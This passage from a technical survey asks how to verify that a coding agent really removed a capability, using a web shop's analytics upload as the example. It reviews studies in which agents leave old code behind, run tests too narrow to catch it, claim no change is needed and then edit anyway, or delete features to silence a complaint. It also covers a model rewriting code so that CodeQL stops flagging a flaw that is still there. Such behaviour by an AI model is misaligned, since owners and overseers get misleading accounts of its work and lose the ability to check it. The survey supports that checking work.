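| Qwen3.8-27B | Clean up old code | 10.0% | 58.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Fix the repository | 5.0% | 56.5% | 21.8% |

Coverage fell by 28.2 to 37.1 points, while recovery changed much less and rose for DeepSeek. GPT-6.1 Sol resolved as many tasks as before with roughly half the deletions. So a repository can pass its tests while still containing much of the old code, even though the benchmark selects old code that causes trouble. Leftover code that uploads data would normally break no tests, so it would be easier to overlook than most of the code in RepoClean.

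The result also qualifies CanItDelete's finding about instructions. Asking for removal makes a large difference compared with not mentioning it, but adding a warning against workarounds to that request makes almost no further difference.

### Agents' own tests and reports

Agents often test their work before they finish, but their tests can be too narrow to expose a faulty removal. In RepoClean, Kimi K3's test checked only that a method was gone, so it passed even though the deletion was a mistake. Tests can also miss old behaviour that should have been removed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of all failed runs, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would actually do or tested a helper, stub or other stand-in. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's test while the live service kept using the old behaviour.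 The equivalent in the web shop would be to test `usage.py` by itself and never place an order to see what leaves the network.

An agent's statements about its own edits are also uncertain evidence. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had five models refactor 60 programs, or restructure the code without changing what it does. The programs were already in good shape. A simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to change or why, and only 454 of the 3,000 turns left the code unchanged. The researchers searched the agents' messages and reasoning for phrases meaning that no further change was needed, then checked whether the agent edited the code in the same turn. On short algorithm programs, agents edited the code anyway in 4.0% to 36.0% of such turns, depending on the model. On larger student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 did so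 in 71.7% of them.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Jiang and colleagues report a precision of 72% for the phrase search, counting a flagged turn as correct if it contained no edits. The other 28% of flagged turns are therefore counted both as search errors and as cases of agents contradicting themselves. Some may be real contradictions, while in others the agent may have written something that only resembled a refusal. The simulated user was also deliberately demanding, so the rates don't represent normal work.

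The same study also found that agents sometimes deleted a function or class and brought it back in a later turn. In the algorithm set, GPT-5.4-mini did this an average of 1.32 times per program, compared with 0.02 times for each of the two Claude models. A check made right after a deletion can therefore miss code that the agent restores later in the session.

### How much to remove

Both deletion benchmarks fix the correct answer in advance. Requests from real owners leave more room for interpretation, and a logging-removal study by Yuan and colleagues (a different team from RepoClean's) shows how much this matters. The study gave agents 387 source files from which developers had once removed logging code. The instructions were to remove at least one piece of logging code, without specifying which or how many.

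Between 95.6% and 100% of the results were valid code, depending on the agent and model, but only 11.1% to 19.6% removed the same logging code as the developer and left everything else alone. In 39.3% to 54.0% of tasks, agents kept something the developer had removed, and in 49.9% to 64.9% they removed something the developer had kept. Agents matched the developer least often, in 5.9% of cases, when the developer had replaced the logging with something else, such as an error message to the caller.

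Much of the mismatch arises because the agents had to guess what the developer wanted. Yuan and colleagues do not treat the developer's change as the only valid one, and a reasonable engineer given the same vague instructions might well have chosen differently. When the agents could read the developer's commit message and any related discussion, and so knew the purpose of the removal, the share of matching edits rose from 11.1% to 22.2% for the weakest combination of agent and model and from 19.6% to 28.2% for the strongest.

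Agents can also delete too readily. *Fixed or Deleted?* asked agents to repair new features that broke a project's rules. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models tested, removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. If success meant only that the violation was gone, 80% of its runs would have succeeded, but only 45% repaired the code. This is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to delete. The models in this experiment deleted code when that was the quickest way to clear a complaint, while those in the SWE-bench tasks kept code when that was enough to pass the tests.

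The same study tested a commercial checker, CodeAssure, that warned the agent if a newly added file had disappeared. Claude Sonnet 5.5 removed the feature in 2 of 125 runs with the warning and in 29 with the warning turned off. For Claude Fable 5.1, the numbers were 0 and 17. The check tracked only whole files, so it was not designed to notice when a repair deleted a validation routine but kept the file around it. This happened in 21 repairs to Python code across all the experiments. The study's author, Laura Wynter, discloses working for the company that makes CodeAssure.

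Clearer requests give better results. DoorDash, the delivery company, uses agents to remove old feature flags, which are settings that turn a piece of code on or off while the program runs. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports on the 50 most recent removals. Engineers accepted 31 as delivered and 14 after revision, and had to step in for the other 5. A removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 on average. These jobs suit an agent well because each flag has a name to search for and an engineer confirms beforehand which of the two behaviours should stay.

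All five failures were incomplete removals. The agent had deleted most of the unneeded code but missed one or two links in a chain of calls that ran through several files. DoorDash's automated checks rejected six of the 50 edits at first, every time because the tests covered too few of the changed lines. The leftover code never caused a test to fail.

### Rewritten copies and motives

None of these experiments would have caught the web shop agent's edit, which left the four fields still reaching the analytics company through `diagnostics.py`. The agent deleted `upload_usage` and the call at checkout, so its deletion recall is 12 out of 12, and a deletion-sensitive check for the function would pass. RepoClean's coverage would be 100%, and its tests would pass because, like the shop's own, they would cover what the program should still do.

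The measures miss behaviour that an agent rewrites elsewhere because they count what an edit removes and mostly ignore what it adds. The same limit would apply to the case in which Ma and colleagues switched off one version of a feature and found a second. How often agents rewrite a behaviour when asked to remove it is therefore unknown. The leftover rates above can't be used to estimate this, because a model could be prone to only one of keeping old code and writing new code that does the same job.

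Flagging every edit outside the deleted code as suspicious would catch the change to `diagnostics.py`, but it would also flag roughly half of all edits, and someone would have to read each one. This estimate comes from the logging experiments of Yuan and colleagues, in which agents changed unrelated code in about 40% to 58% of tasks.

The experiments also do not establish why models leave code behind. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the term "deletion avoidance" for what can be observed in patches and make no claim about intent. Their results fit a lack of skill fairly well. Telling models not to use workarounds had little effect, but showing them the exact lines to delete helped a lot, as expected if they had trouble finding where a deletion should end. A small amount of extra training also reduced the leftovers. However, no task in any of these studies gave the model a reason to keep the old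 code, so the rates only describe how often leftovers occur without one. An agent with such a reason might leave more code behind, or leave it in places that a comparison of deleted lines would miss.

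## How accurate taint analysis is on known cases

The deletion experiments score what an edit removes, while taint analysis examines the whole program after the edit. It marks data at a source, follows it through the code, and raises an alarm if it can reach a sink. Static taint analysis does this without running the code, while other forms label data in a running program or in an agent's session.

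Almost all the measurements come from computer security, where the source is usually something an attacker can control, such as a web request, and the sink is an operation the attacker could abuse, such as a database command. The test cases are known vulnerabilities, flaws that people have publicly recorded and usually fixed.

### From code to alarm

After the agent's edit, the shop's `diagnostics.py` might contain these four lines:

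```
usage = load_usage(order.customer)
report = {"load_time": order.load_time}
report["basket"] = usage.basket
post(ANALYTICS_URL, report)
```

An analyser first translates the code into an intermediate representation, a form that is easier to compute with than text. Yao, Gu and Yan (2026) built *PyFlow*, an analyser for Python that finds all the program's files, parses each one into a syntax tree and works out which classes inherit from which. It then builds a control-flow graph for every function to record the order in which statements can run, including after an error. A short Python expression can contain several operations, so PyFlow gives each one its own place in the graph. This makes the graph three to five times larger but lets the analyser follow data within an expression.

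The analyser builds a data-dependence graph from this. An arrow runs from each operation that sets a value to each operation that later uses it, unless something overwrites the value in between. In the example, arrows run from line 1 to line 3 through `usage`, from line 2 to line 3 through `report`, and from line 3 to line 4 through `report`.

Rules define which points are sources and sinks. For the shop, one rule could name the result of `load_usage` as a source, and another could name any call to `post` with the analytics company's address as a sink. The analyser then searches for a route along the arrows and finds one through lines 1, 3 and 4. The alarm lists those lines so the owner can check them. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, stores the program as a database, and its rules are queries on that database. Joern, an open-source tool, can start at the sink and follow the arrows backwards.

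In a real program these steps are spread over many functions, so the analyser matches each call's arguments with the function's parameters, and the function's result with the place that called it. PyFlow works out which inputs of a function can reach which outputs, then reuses the answer wherever the program calls that function. This requires identifying which function each call leads to, which in Python often isn't determined until the program runs.

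A sanitizer is a function that makes data safe. If the shop had a function that stripped the four usage fields from a report, the owner could list it as a sanitizer, and the analyser would stop following the data there. Ready-made security rules include sanitizers for a different purpose. For example, escaping text so that a browser cannot execute it protects against an attacker, but the customer's basket would still leave the shop.

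Calls to outside libraries are the hardest part, because the analyser usually doesn't read the library's code. It relies on summaries of how data passes through each library function, and has to make an assumption when there is no summary. As Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) explain in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, CodeQL assumes that such a call passes no data on, which avoids false alarms but can miss real flows. Joern assumes the opposite, that every input may affect every output. Baker Effendi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies*, measured the effect of that assumption on 189 small Java tests. Without handwritten summaries, Joern raised false alarms on 36 of the 53 safe tests and caught 119 of the 136 unsafe ones. With them, it raised false alarms on 17 and caught 118.

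### The web shop's four failed removals

An analyser with the two rules above would flag a Guard-and-Go patch. It might do so even if nobody could ever turn the setting on, because a typical taint analyser analyses both outcomes of a condition.

The rules name data and a destination, not a place in the code, so they still apply if the upload moves to another file, but the tool may miss it. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against patterns, in a configuration where taint rules follow data only within a single file. In that configuration, Semgrep would miss an upload if the code loads the record in one file and sends it from another.

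The agent's actual edit, with new code in `diagnostics.py`, also triggers the alarm, as the four-line example shows. But the analyser detects a rewritten copy only if it starts from a listed source and ends at a listed sink. It would miss new code that collected the same facts from somewhere other than the usage record, or sent them through a channel that no rule mentions. A tool that follows only copied data would also miss an implicit flow, in which the basket only influences a value that the code sends.

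Taint analysis would probably miss an analytics library that gathers the fields by itself, because neither the source nor the sink is in the shop's code. The owner could run the analysis on the libraries too, but when Baker Effendi and colleagues did this for the small Java tests, Joern's run time rose from under two seconds to 103 seconds. Including the libraries also wouldn't help with a setting on the hosting platform or a service run by another company, where there may be no code to analyse.

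### Scores on small tests and on real projects

Baker Effendi and colleagues compared Joern, Semgrep and CodeQL on three sets of small programs, each with a known answer. Each pair of percentages in the table shows recall, then the false positive rate. The Joern results are from runs with its handwritten summaries.

| Tool | Java | Python | JavaScript | Run time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
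| Joern | 86.8% / 32.1% | 72.5% / 35.3% | 79.5% / 56.8% | 1 to 7 seconds | 0.3 GB |
| Semgrep | 73.5% / 26.4% | 37.5% / 29.4% | 4.3% / 2.3% | 15 to 17 seconds | 0.1 GB |
| CodeQL | 68.4% / 30.2% | 57.5% / 14.7% | 72.6% / 29.5% | 45 to 94 seconds | 1.0 to 1.3 GB |

Joern caught the most known cases in every language, but in JavaScript it flagged more than half of the safe programs. Baker Effendi and colleagues built the Joern engine they were testing and wrote the JavaScript tests, so Joern's lead deserves some caution. The test programs are also tiny compared with a working shop's code.

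Recall is lower on real software than on short test programs. Yao and colleagues ran nine tools on 240 short Python programs, half with a planted flaw and half with it corrected, and then on 108 recorded vulnerabilities from 62 open-source projects. They had patched versions for 98 of these vulnerabilities. An alarm counted as correct if it named the right kind of flaw in the right function of the vulnerable version, and an alarm on the patched version counted as false. Recall fell from 40.8% on the short programs to 31.8% on the real ones for CodeQL, from 65.8% to 40.7% for Semgrep, and from 70.5% to 11.9% for Snyk, a commercial scanner. PyFlow had the highest recall on the real code, at 48.1%. The other tools ran with their default rules, and some tuning might have improved their results.

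Results for Java are worse still. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that CodeQL's standard rules had a recall of 20.0% and an average precision of 0.055 on 130 known vulnerabilities, compared with a precision of 72.3% in the Python study. Much of the gap in precision probably comes from how the two teams count. Wang and colleagues take all the paths that CodeQL reports in the vulnerable program and calculate the share that pass through code the fix later changed. An alarm about another genuine flaw therefore counts as false. A vulnerability that CodeQL misses scores zero, so with a recall of 20.0% the average cannot exceed 0.20.

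The low recall is the more serious problem for a removal check. An owner with a rule for one upload won't get thousands of alarms about unrelated matters. But if a tool misses most of the flaws it was designed to find, its failure to flag the upload is weak evidence that the upload was removed.

### Why CodeQL raises false alarms

Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects and examined the ten rules with the most false alarms. These rules produced 19,456 alarms that did not match the recorded vulnerability and found only 7 of the 81 vulnerabilities they should have covered. Because the study selected rules for their false alarms, these figures show CodeQL near its worst.

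They then reviewed 500 false alarms by hand. In 36.6%, CodeQL had missed a check or a restriction that made the data safe. Another 29.4% were in code an attacker couldn't reach, such as tests and offline tools. In 27.6%, the value came from a trusted source, such as an administrator or the program itself, or only trusted people could see the result. The remaining alarms concerned the handling of locks (5.0%) and sinks that did not do what the rule assumed (1.4%).

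Some of these causes wouldn't affect the shop's owner. A privacy request depends only on whether the data leaves, not on whether an attacker or an administrator controls it, so many of the alarms about trust wouldn't arise. Missed checks would still cause false alarms. If the diagnostics routine dropped the usage fields just before sending, a tool that failed to recognise this would report an upload that no longer happens.

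Sajadi and colleagues also rewrote the rules to recognise the harmless patterns. The new rules removed 409 of the 500 alarms the researchers had reviewed (81.8%), but only 3,158 of 20,000 in the wider set (15.8%). They also suppressed 7 of the 56 correct reports. The difference in removal rates shows how much the harmless patterns depend on the project. One refinement, for example, recognised particular functions that only authorised users could reach, and another project would have different functions.

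Coding agents can do some of this tailoring. The researchers gave Codex and Claude Code 50 false alarms from outside the reviewed sample and asked for a rule that would stop raising each one. Each agent succeeded on 14 when writing rules from scratch. Codex succeeded on 28 and Claude Code on 31 when they could start from one of the researchers' refined rules. About two thirds of the rules written from scratch did not compile, which accounts for most of the failures in that condition.

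### Rules written for a single flaw

The shop's owner needs a rule for only one program, rather than a general rule that has to fit thousands. QLCoder, Wang and colleagues' system, shows how much a specific rule can gain. It gives a coding agent the description of a vulnerability, the developer's fix, and the program before and after it. The agent writes a CodeQL query, the system runs it on both versions, and the agent revises it for up to ten rounds. A query succeeds if it reports at least one path through the changed code before the fix and none through that code afterwards.

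QLCoder succeeded on 94 of 176 vulnerabilities (53.4%). On the 130 vulnerabilities also used in the comparison above, its queries had a recall of 80.0% and an average precision of 0.672, compared with 20.0% and 0.055 for the same engine with standard rules. A query took about an hour to produce and cost $2.90 on average.

These figures don't predict how a rule would perform on an unseen edit, because the agent could see the fix while writing the query, and Wang and colleagues scored the query on the same two versions. Recall was 80.0%, but the success rate was only 53.4% because many queries found the flaw but either kept reporting it after the fix or failed in some other way to tell the versions apart. In a smaller test on 20 vulnerabilities, an agent that had only the feedback loop, without QLCoder's reference tools, found the flaw in 55% of cases and told the versions apart in 10%.

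### Scanning the program before and after a fix

Checking a fix by scanning the program again is established practice. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, describes several systems that do this, including RLFixer, which reruns its leak detector on the patched program to confirm that the leaks it found are gone. According to Cao and colleagues, GitHub evaluates its assistant's suggested repairs in much the same way, counting a suggestion as successful if the alarm disappears, no new one appears and the tests pass.

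An owner could use the same method to check a removal, by scanning the shop before and after the agent's edit. The most relevant test of a scanner is therefore whether it can distinguish a program that contains a flaw from the same program with the flaw removed. A scanner that flags both versions would report successful removals as failures, and one that flags neither would miss failed removals. Recall on vulnerable programs alone doesn't measure this ability, because a tool that flagged every program would score 100%.

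Tang and colleagues ran the largest such test. They collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ programs from 1,116 open-source projects, covering 2016 to 2025. They ran three releases of CodeQL, one configuration of Semgrep and three releases of Infer, which mainly looks for memory errors and similar faults. They counted a version as flagged if the tool raised at least one relevant alarm in the files they had selected for that version, all changed by a commit.

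| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |

Semgrep flagged fixed programs slightly more often than vulnerable ones. CodeQL's recall nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, but its false positive rate rose just as much, so the newer release flagged more programs of both kinds. Only Infer's 2024 release separated the two groups at all, and its 2026 release no longer did. Tang and colleagues also compared the number of alarms. For every tool, the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable version had more alarms than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting a tie as half, was between 49.5% and 52.6%, compared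 with 50% for guessing.

Much of Semgrep's result comes from one general rule that flags every call to `memset`, a standard C function that fills a block of memory. The rule produced 63% of all the alarms that counted, firing in 3,837 vulnerable versions and 3,932 fixed ones. A fix rarely removes such calls and can even add one.

CodeQL's 2024 release gave a similar result on HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. It warned about an overflow check both before and after a fix for an unrelated vulnerability involving an empty header in a web request. The study counts these warnings as one correct alarm and one false alarm, though neither concerns that vulnerability. In the shop, a warning about how `diagnostics.py` handles error messages could likewise appear both before and after the edit and give the owner no information about the upload.

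The study is weaker evidence against taint analysis than the table suggests. Only 29 of Semgrep's 170 rules were taint rules, and most of the others matched risky calls or local patterns. The scoring was also crude: when the researchers examined 20 groups of matching vulnerable and fixed versions where Semgrep's performance dropped most, 11 had been scored on different files before and after the fix. In the cases they examined for CodeQL, 6 of 39 alarms involved a line that the fix had changed. They chose these cases because the scores had fallen sharply, so the proportions may not hold for the whole collection. The sample also contains no fixes that are known to have failed, which are the ones an owner would most want to detect.

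The study does rule out using the presence or number of alarms in the edited files as a test of removal. The owner has to compare a particular path, from the usage record to the analytics company, in the old and new versions. QLCoder's standard for success uses a similar comparison, and its agent met that standard for little more than half of the vulnerabilities, even with the fix available.

Taint analysis can also stop reporting a path while the flaw remains. Cao and colleagues had a language model make ordinary-looking code changes that preserved the flaw, with up to three attempts for each of 172 flows that CodeQL had previously detected. CodeQL stopped reporting 26.2% of those flows.

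### Time, memory and incomplete scans

Most scans are fast enough to run after every edit, but some take far longer. PyFlow's solver took a median of 6.8 seconds on the real Python programs it finished. It failed to finish 45 of the 206 versions within ten minutes, and Yao and colleagues counted each of these as no detection. In the C and C++ study, the 2026 release of CodeQL took a median of 73 seconds to analyse a program, but one run in twenty took more than 56 minutes, and the largest used about 38 GB of memory. Semgrep took a median of 62 seconds and used a median of 183 MB of memory. On BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, two of CodeQL's 98 queries were still running after 12 hours. A later attempt that ran fewer queries and read the code incompletely finished in about a minute.

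An incomplete scan is more dangerous for the shop's owner than a slow one because it can look like a clean result. All 20,000 of Semgrep's runs reported success, but of the 19,744 that Tang and colleagues used for scoring, 79.0% had recorded a parsing problem or a rule that timed out, and in another 109 Semgrep had scanned no files. With Infer's 2026 release, 4,120 of the results that ended as successes came from runs that had originally captured no source code.

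The owner should therefore confirm that the tool read `diagnostics.py` and finished applying the relevant rule before taking a lack of warnings as a good sign. This is easier to confirm for a small Python shop than for a large C program, which the tool may need to build first.

### Whether a removal request makes the task easier

Taint analysis should do better here than it did in the security studies. The removal request names the data and the destination, so the owner can write one rule for them instead of depending on a general collection. On the same 130 vulnerabilities, specific queries found four times as many as CodeQL's standard rules. The owner can also test the rule on the old version of the program, where the capability certainly works, while a search for unknown flaws has no such version to test on. If the rule raises no alarm on the old `upload_usage`, it is faulty, and the owner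 can repair it before the agent starts.

But passing that test shows only that the rule recognises the old upload. A failed removal may take a form that nobody anticipated, and a restored function may use a sink that nobody listed. QLCoder's agent could study the exact code used to score its queries, so its 80.0% recall is probably too high an estimate for a rule written before the edit.

Taint analysis can miss a flow even when the owner has described the source and sink correctly, because it may lose track of the data between them. Tang and colleagues studied a missed flaw in Nagios, a program that monitors computer networks, in which one function could pass an empty value to another that didn't expect it. The CodeQL configuration had no rule for this, so they added one, but CodeQL still found nothing in the same code because its analysis did not track the empty value from the first function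 to the second. PyFlow's misses on the short Python programs had similar causes, including library functions with incomplete summaries.

To catch uploads through unlisted sinks, such as a new library or another company, the owner could treat every network transmission as a sink. The shop's card payments would then also raise an alarm if they included the customer's number, so the owner would have to list them as permitted. That list might have a handful of entries for a small shop, but in a large system somebody would have to decide about hundreds of transmissions. The analyser would no longer report any route that was permitted by mistake.

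## Checking whether any path to the capability remains

If the request means that no path to the capability should remain, reachability analysis can check the edit. It looks for a chain of calls from an entry point to the unwanted operation, without tracking data as taint analysis does. Its reliability depends on whether the tool has found every call the program can make.

### Building the call graph and searching it

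The owner, or whoever wrote the tool, first lists the operations that the capability needs. For the upload, these are `post` and any other function that opens a network connection. The tool then builds the call graph, with an arrow for each possible call. Starting from the entry points, it marks the functions they call, then the functions those call, and continues until it finds no new ones. If E is the set of entry points, Reach(E) the set of marked functions and T the list of operations, the capability appears to be gone when

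Reach(E) ∩ T = ∅

Running the same search on the old version shows which paths the edit removed or added.

The search is easy once the arrows are drawn, but deciding where they go is hard. A line such as `post(url, report)` usually names its target, but in `sender.send(report)` the target depends on what kind of object `sender` is when the line runs. If the shop has two kinds, `EmailSender` and `AnalyticsSender`, each with its own `send`, class hierarchy analysis draws an arrow to both. Rapid type analysis leaves out `AnalyticsSender` if no reachable code creates one. Variable type analysis also works out which kinds of object `sender` can hold. The last two analyses remove arrows that no run would follow, but they can also remove real ones if the tool misses the place where the program creates the object.

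The tool also needs the right entry points. When a customer places an order, the web framework calls the shop's checkout function, and nothing in the shop's own code does. Unless that function is listed as an entry point, the tool would treat the whole checkout as unreachable. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) describes such a case in fabric, a Python tool for running commands on other machines. Fabric's packaging information, not its code, names the function that starts the program. With entry points taken from the code alone, only 1 of fabric's 81 functions was reachable, even in a call graph that researchers had drawn by hand. Treating every public function as an entry point avoids this problem, but then a leftover `upload_usage` that nothing calls would also count as reachable.

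### When the program needs the network for something else

The relevant part of the shop's call graph looked like this before the edit:

```
checkout -> charge_card      -> post
checkout -> upload_usage     -> load_usage, post
checkout -> send_diagnostics -> post
```

After the agent's edit it looks like this:

```
checkout -> charge_card      -> post
checkout -> send_diagnostics -> load_usage, post
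```

A search for paths to `post` can't distinguish this edit from a successful removal. Either way, the path through `upload_usage` disappears, no new path to `post` appears, and the paths for card payments and diagnostics remain. A more specific search can also look at the destination or the data:

| What the check looks for | Old version | Only `upload_usage` and its call deleted | Agent's edit |
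|---|---|---|---|
| A path from checkout to `post` | Found | Found | Found |
| A path from checkout to `post` with the analytics company's address | Found | Found | Found |
| Paths from checkout to both `load_usage` and `post` with that address | Found | Not found | Found |

In the shop, checking the destination isn't enough, because the analytics company that receives the upload also receives the diagnostic reports, which the owner wants to keep. The destination address is also a value rather than a function, so it doesn't appear in an ordinary call graph. A tool can read the address from the call if the programmer wrote it there, but probably not if the program loads it from a settings file.

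Searching for `load_usage` as well gives the right answer here, partly by luck. If the checkout page also used the customer's history to suggest products, the check would find both paths even after a clean deletion. Finding both paths shows only that the checkout code can read the history and contact the company. Establishing that the history ends up in the message requires data-flow tracking.

A reachability check works better when the edit removes the program's last legitimate use of an operation. If the shop took no card payments and sent no diagnostics, any remaining path to `post` would be suspicious. The check would find an upload that the agent moved to another file or rewrote, as long as the new code still reached a listed operation. Like taint analysis, it would also flag a Guard-and-Go patch.

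### Forbidden names and forbidden paths

A simpler check searches the code for forbidden names, such as `upload_usage` or `post`. It takes almost no time and needs no call graph. But it misses a function that has been renamed, and a search of one file misses calls made indirectly through another file. It can also flag a comment, or an old function that nothing calls. A reachability check avoids these errors if its call graph is correct. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) planted eight violations in the author's own trading application. A reachability check caught all eight, while a list of forbidden names caught two. This was one small test, and the check's developer chose the violations.

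A reachability check still depends on a list, but the list contains the operations at the end of each path. It can be shorter and more stable. A program may have hundreds of functions that use the network, while the standard library that comes with the language has far fewer that open a connection.

### Capslock's map of capabilities

Google (2023) released Capslock, a tool that applies this idea to Go programs. It follows calls from a package through all its outside dependencies until it reaches privileged operations in Go's standard library. According to Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do*, the tool builds the call graph with variable type analysis. There is also a Java version and an experimental Rust version.

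Capslock assigns capabilities to whole packages first and then to individual functions. For example, it puts Go's `os` package in a general "operating system" category, then moves `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, to the "files" category. For each capability it finds, it can print an example path. One path in Google's documentation passes through six functions, from the start of Capslock's own program to a call that runs another program. A reviewer can follow such a path in the code and judge whether the program can actually take it.

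The categories are too coarse for the web shop's request. The single category "network" covers connecting to another computer, connecting to a local service and waiting for incoming connections. It doesn't record what the data is or who receives it. If the shop were written in Go, Capslock would report "network" before the edit, after the agent's edit and after a clean deletion.

Capslock also has categories for code it can't analyze, including code written in C, calls that run other programs, and some uses of reflection, which lets a program choose types and functions while it runs. Google's *Caveats* explains that Capslock reports reflection so that capabilities "are not missed without any indication to the user". An owner who sees no "network" entry but two "unanalyzed" ones knows the result is incomplete. But Capslock doesn't warn that if two parts of a program change certain kinds of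 variable at the same time, the program can end up calling almost any function.

Capslock can also report paths that never run. Google's example is a function that reads a file only if one of its parameters is true. Capslock reports file access for every caller, even one that always passes false. Over-reporting is often preferable in a removal check, because Capslock also reports old upload code behind a setting that is currently off.

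The comparison tools built on Capslock look mainly for added capabilities, but the shop's owner needs to know whether one was removed. Google's *capslock* (2025) includes a command that lists the capabilities added between two versions of a program. This helps when a new version of an outside library gains network access, but a failed removal may add no capabilities. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) runs Capslock after each change and by default rejects an edit only if it adds a capability. In strict mode, it also rejects an edit that removes one, so a successful removal could fail the check while an edit that left the capability in place would pass.

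The owner would need to reverse this rule and reject the edit unless the capability disappears. They would also need finer categories. Capcheck accepts a custom map, so the owner could mark `load_usage` as a sensitive operation and see which parts of the program can reach it. The recommended settings are less helpful because they exclude files and the network as too noisy.

### Sensitive operations in Java packages

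Any capability map depends on someone's choice of operations. In *What's in a Package?*, Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues (2024) tried to make that choice repeatable for Java. They compiled a list of 227 functions that give access to files, the network or system processes, drawing on the standard library's documentation, the fixes for 255 known vulnerabilities and examples of common security weaknesses. They sorted these functions into 15 capabilities, four of which concern the network: connections, web requests, sockets (the endpoints of a connection) and directory services. These four are finer than Capslock's single network category, but they still don't identify what data is sent or to whom.

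Researchers disagree widely about which functions belong on such a list. Rahman and colleagues found 14 earlier lists, which ranged from 2 to 3,585 functions. Of the 3,866 different functions on them, only 16 appeared on more than three lists. The team narrowed these to 11, 9 of which their own method had identified. One of the two it missed was `URL.getContent()`, which can fetch data over the network. Until they added it, a removal check based on their list could have missed a path ending in that function.

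They then searched call graphs to see which of the 227 functions each package could reach. Packages that did similar jobs differed greatly. For example, `dagger` and `spring-context` both supply a program's components with the objects they need, but `dagger` reached none of the 15 capabilities and `spring-context` reached 10. Across 4,183 versions of 45 popular packages, a version's own code made an average of 72 sensitive calls, and its dependencies added another 168. A check of only the program's own code would therefore miss most of these calls, as in the Zoom case.

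Including the dependencies reduced the number of web-request calls in the graph from about 15,000 to 4,400. This doesn't mean that the packages made fewer requests, because the graph can omit calls that the program still makes. The tool draws no arrow if it can't find the code behind a call, and that code often belongs to a web server that the owner chooses separately.

A more precise call graph may also lose real network calls. Rahman and colleagues compared class hierarchy analysis with rapid type analysis, which is more precise, on 34 packages and their dependencies. Rapid type analysis produced 39.3% fewer arrows but kept 97.4% of the pairs linking a package to a sensitive function it could reach. For network connections, it kept only 80 of 100 pairs. The researchers count the lost pairs as false paths, but some were probably real. Many involved reading from a connection object, which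 Java's own library usually creates, and the tool did not analyse that library's code.

The researchers also ran two tools on the packages' own code. The tools agreed in 95.9% of cases on whether a package reached a given capability, but less often on the specific functions, which a removal check usually needs. One tool reported 583 pairs and the other 671, with 551 in common.

### How often call graphs miss real calls

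A tool builds a static call graph without running the program. The direct way to find calls missing from the graph is to run the program, record its calls and check whether the graph contains them. Any recorded call that isn't there is a definite miss. The number of misses found this way is a minimum, since no set of test runs makes every possible call.

*DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) compared static call graphs with the calls recorded while running the test suites of 50 open-source Python projects. PyCG, the tool used to build the static graphs, succeeded on 39 projects. On the other 11, it ran for more than six hours, used too much memory or crashed. For the 39 projects, 51% of the calls recorded at run time were missing from the static graphs.

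That figure probably overstates the problem for a removal check. Of the called functions that PyCG missed, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as `strip`, which removes spaces from text and can't upload anything. About another 12% were counted as missed because the two tools gave the same function different names.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested findings that no path leads to a function, the result that matters more to the shop's owner. They used call graphs from Joern, an open-source analyser, for two small Python programs: asciinema, which records and shares terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains. They then ran the programs to see whether the supposedly unreachable functions would execute.

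| Program | Functions with no path in the graph | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 123 of 134 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 24 of 98 | 19 |

In asciinema, the project's own test script alone ran 86 of the 123 functions. The 113 that eventually ran included the function that sends recordings to a server. If the owner of asciinema had asked an agent to remove uploads, this check would have reported no path to the upload code even if the agent had changed nothing.

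A few missing arrows caused many of the errors. asciinema stores the code for each command, such as "record" or "play", in a variable and later calls it through that variable. Joern did not connect the two steps, so it missed everything the commands do. Restoring four arrows made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Joern also missed calls that aren't written as calls in the code, such as when Python runs a function because the program reads a property of an object.

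These error rates don't apply to Python programs in general, because the researchers chose the two programs for having Joern graphs that disagreed with hand-drawn ones, which makes errors more likely. The results also depend on how the researchers extracted calls from Joern's data, although a broader method made only 10 more of asciinema's 123 functions reachable and no more of Sublist3r's. A newer release of Joern gave the same verdicts.

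The hand-drawn graphs also miss some paths, even though they took an average of 10 hours per project to draw. In asciinema, 66 functions had no path in either Joern's graph or the hand-drawn one, but 57 of them ran. This may be partly because the people who drew the graphs didn't mean to include some kinds of call, such as property reads.

Phone apps cause similar difficulties because the operating system and outside frameworks start much of their code. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 tools on 1,000 Android apps and compared the call graphs with the methods that ran during five minutes of random input. On average, the tools missed 61% of those methods. Only 126 apps worked with every tool, so the direct comparisons between tools use only those apps, which were probably among the simpler ones.

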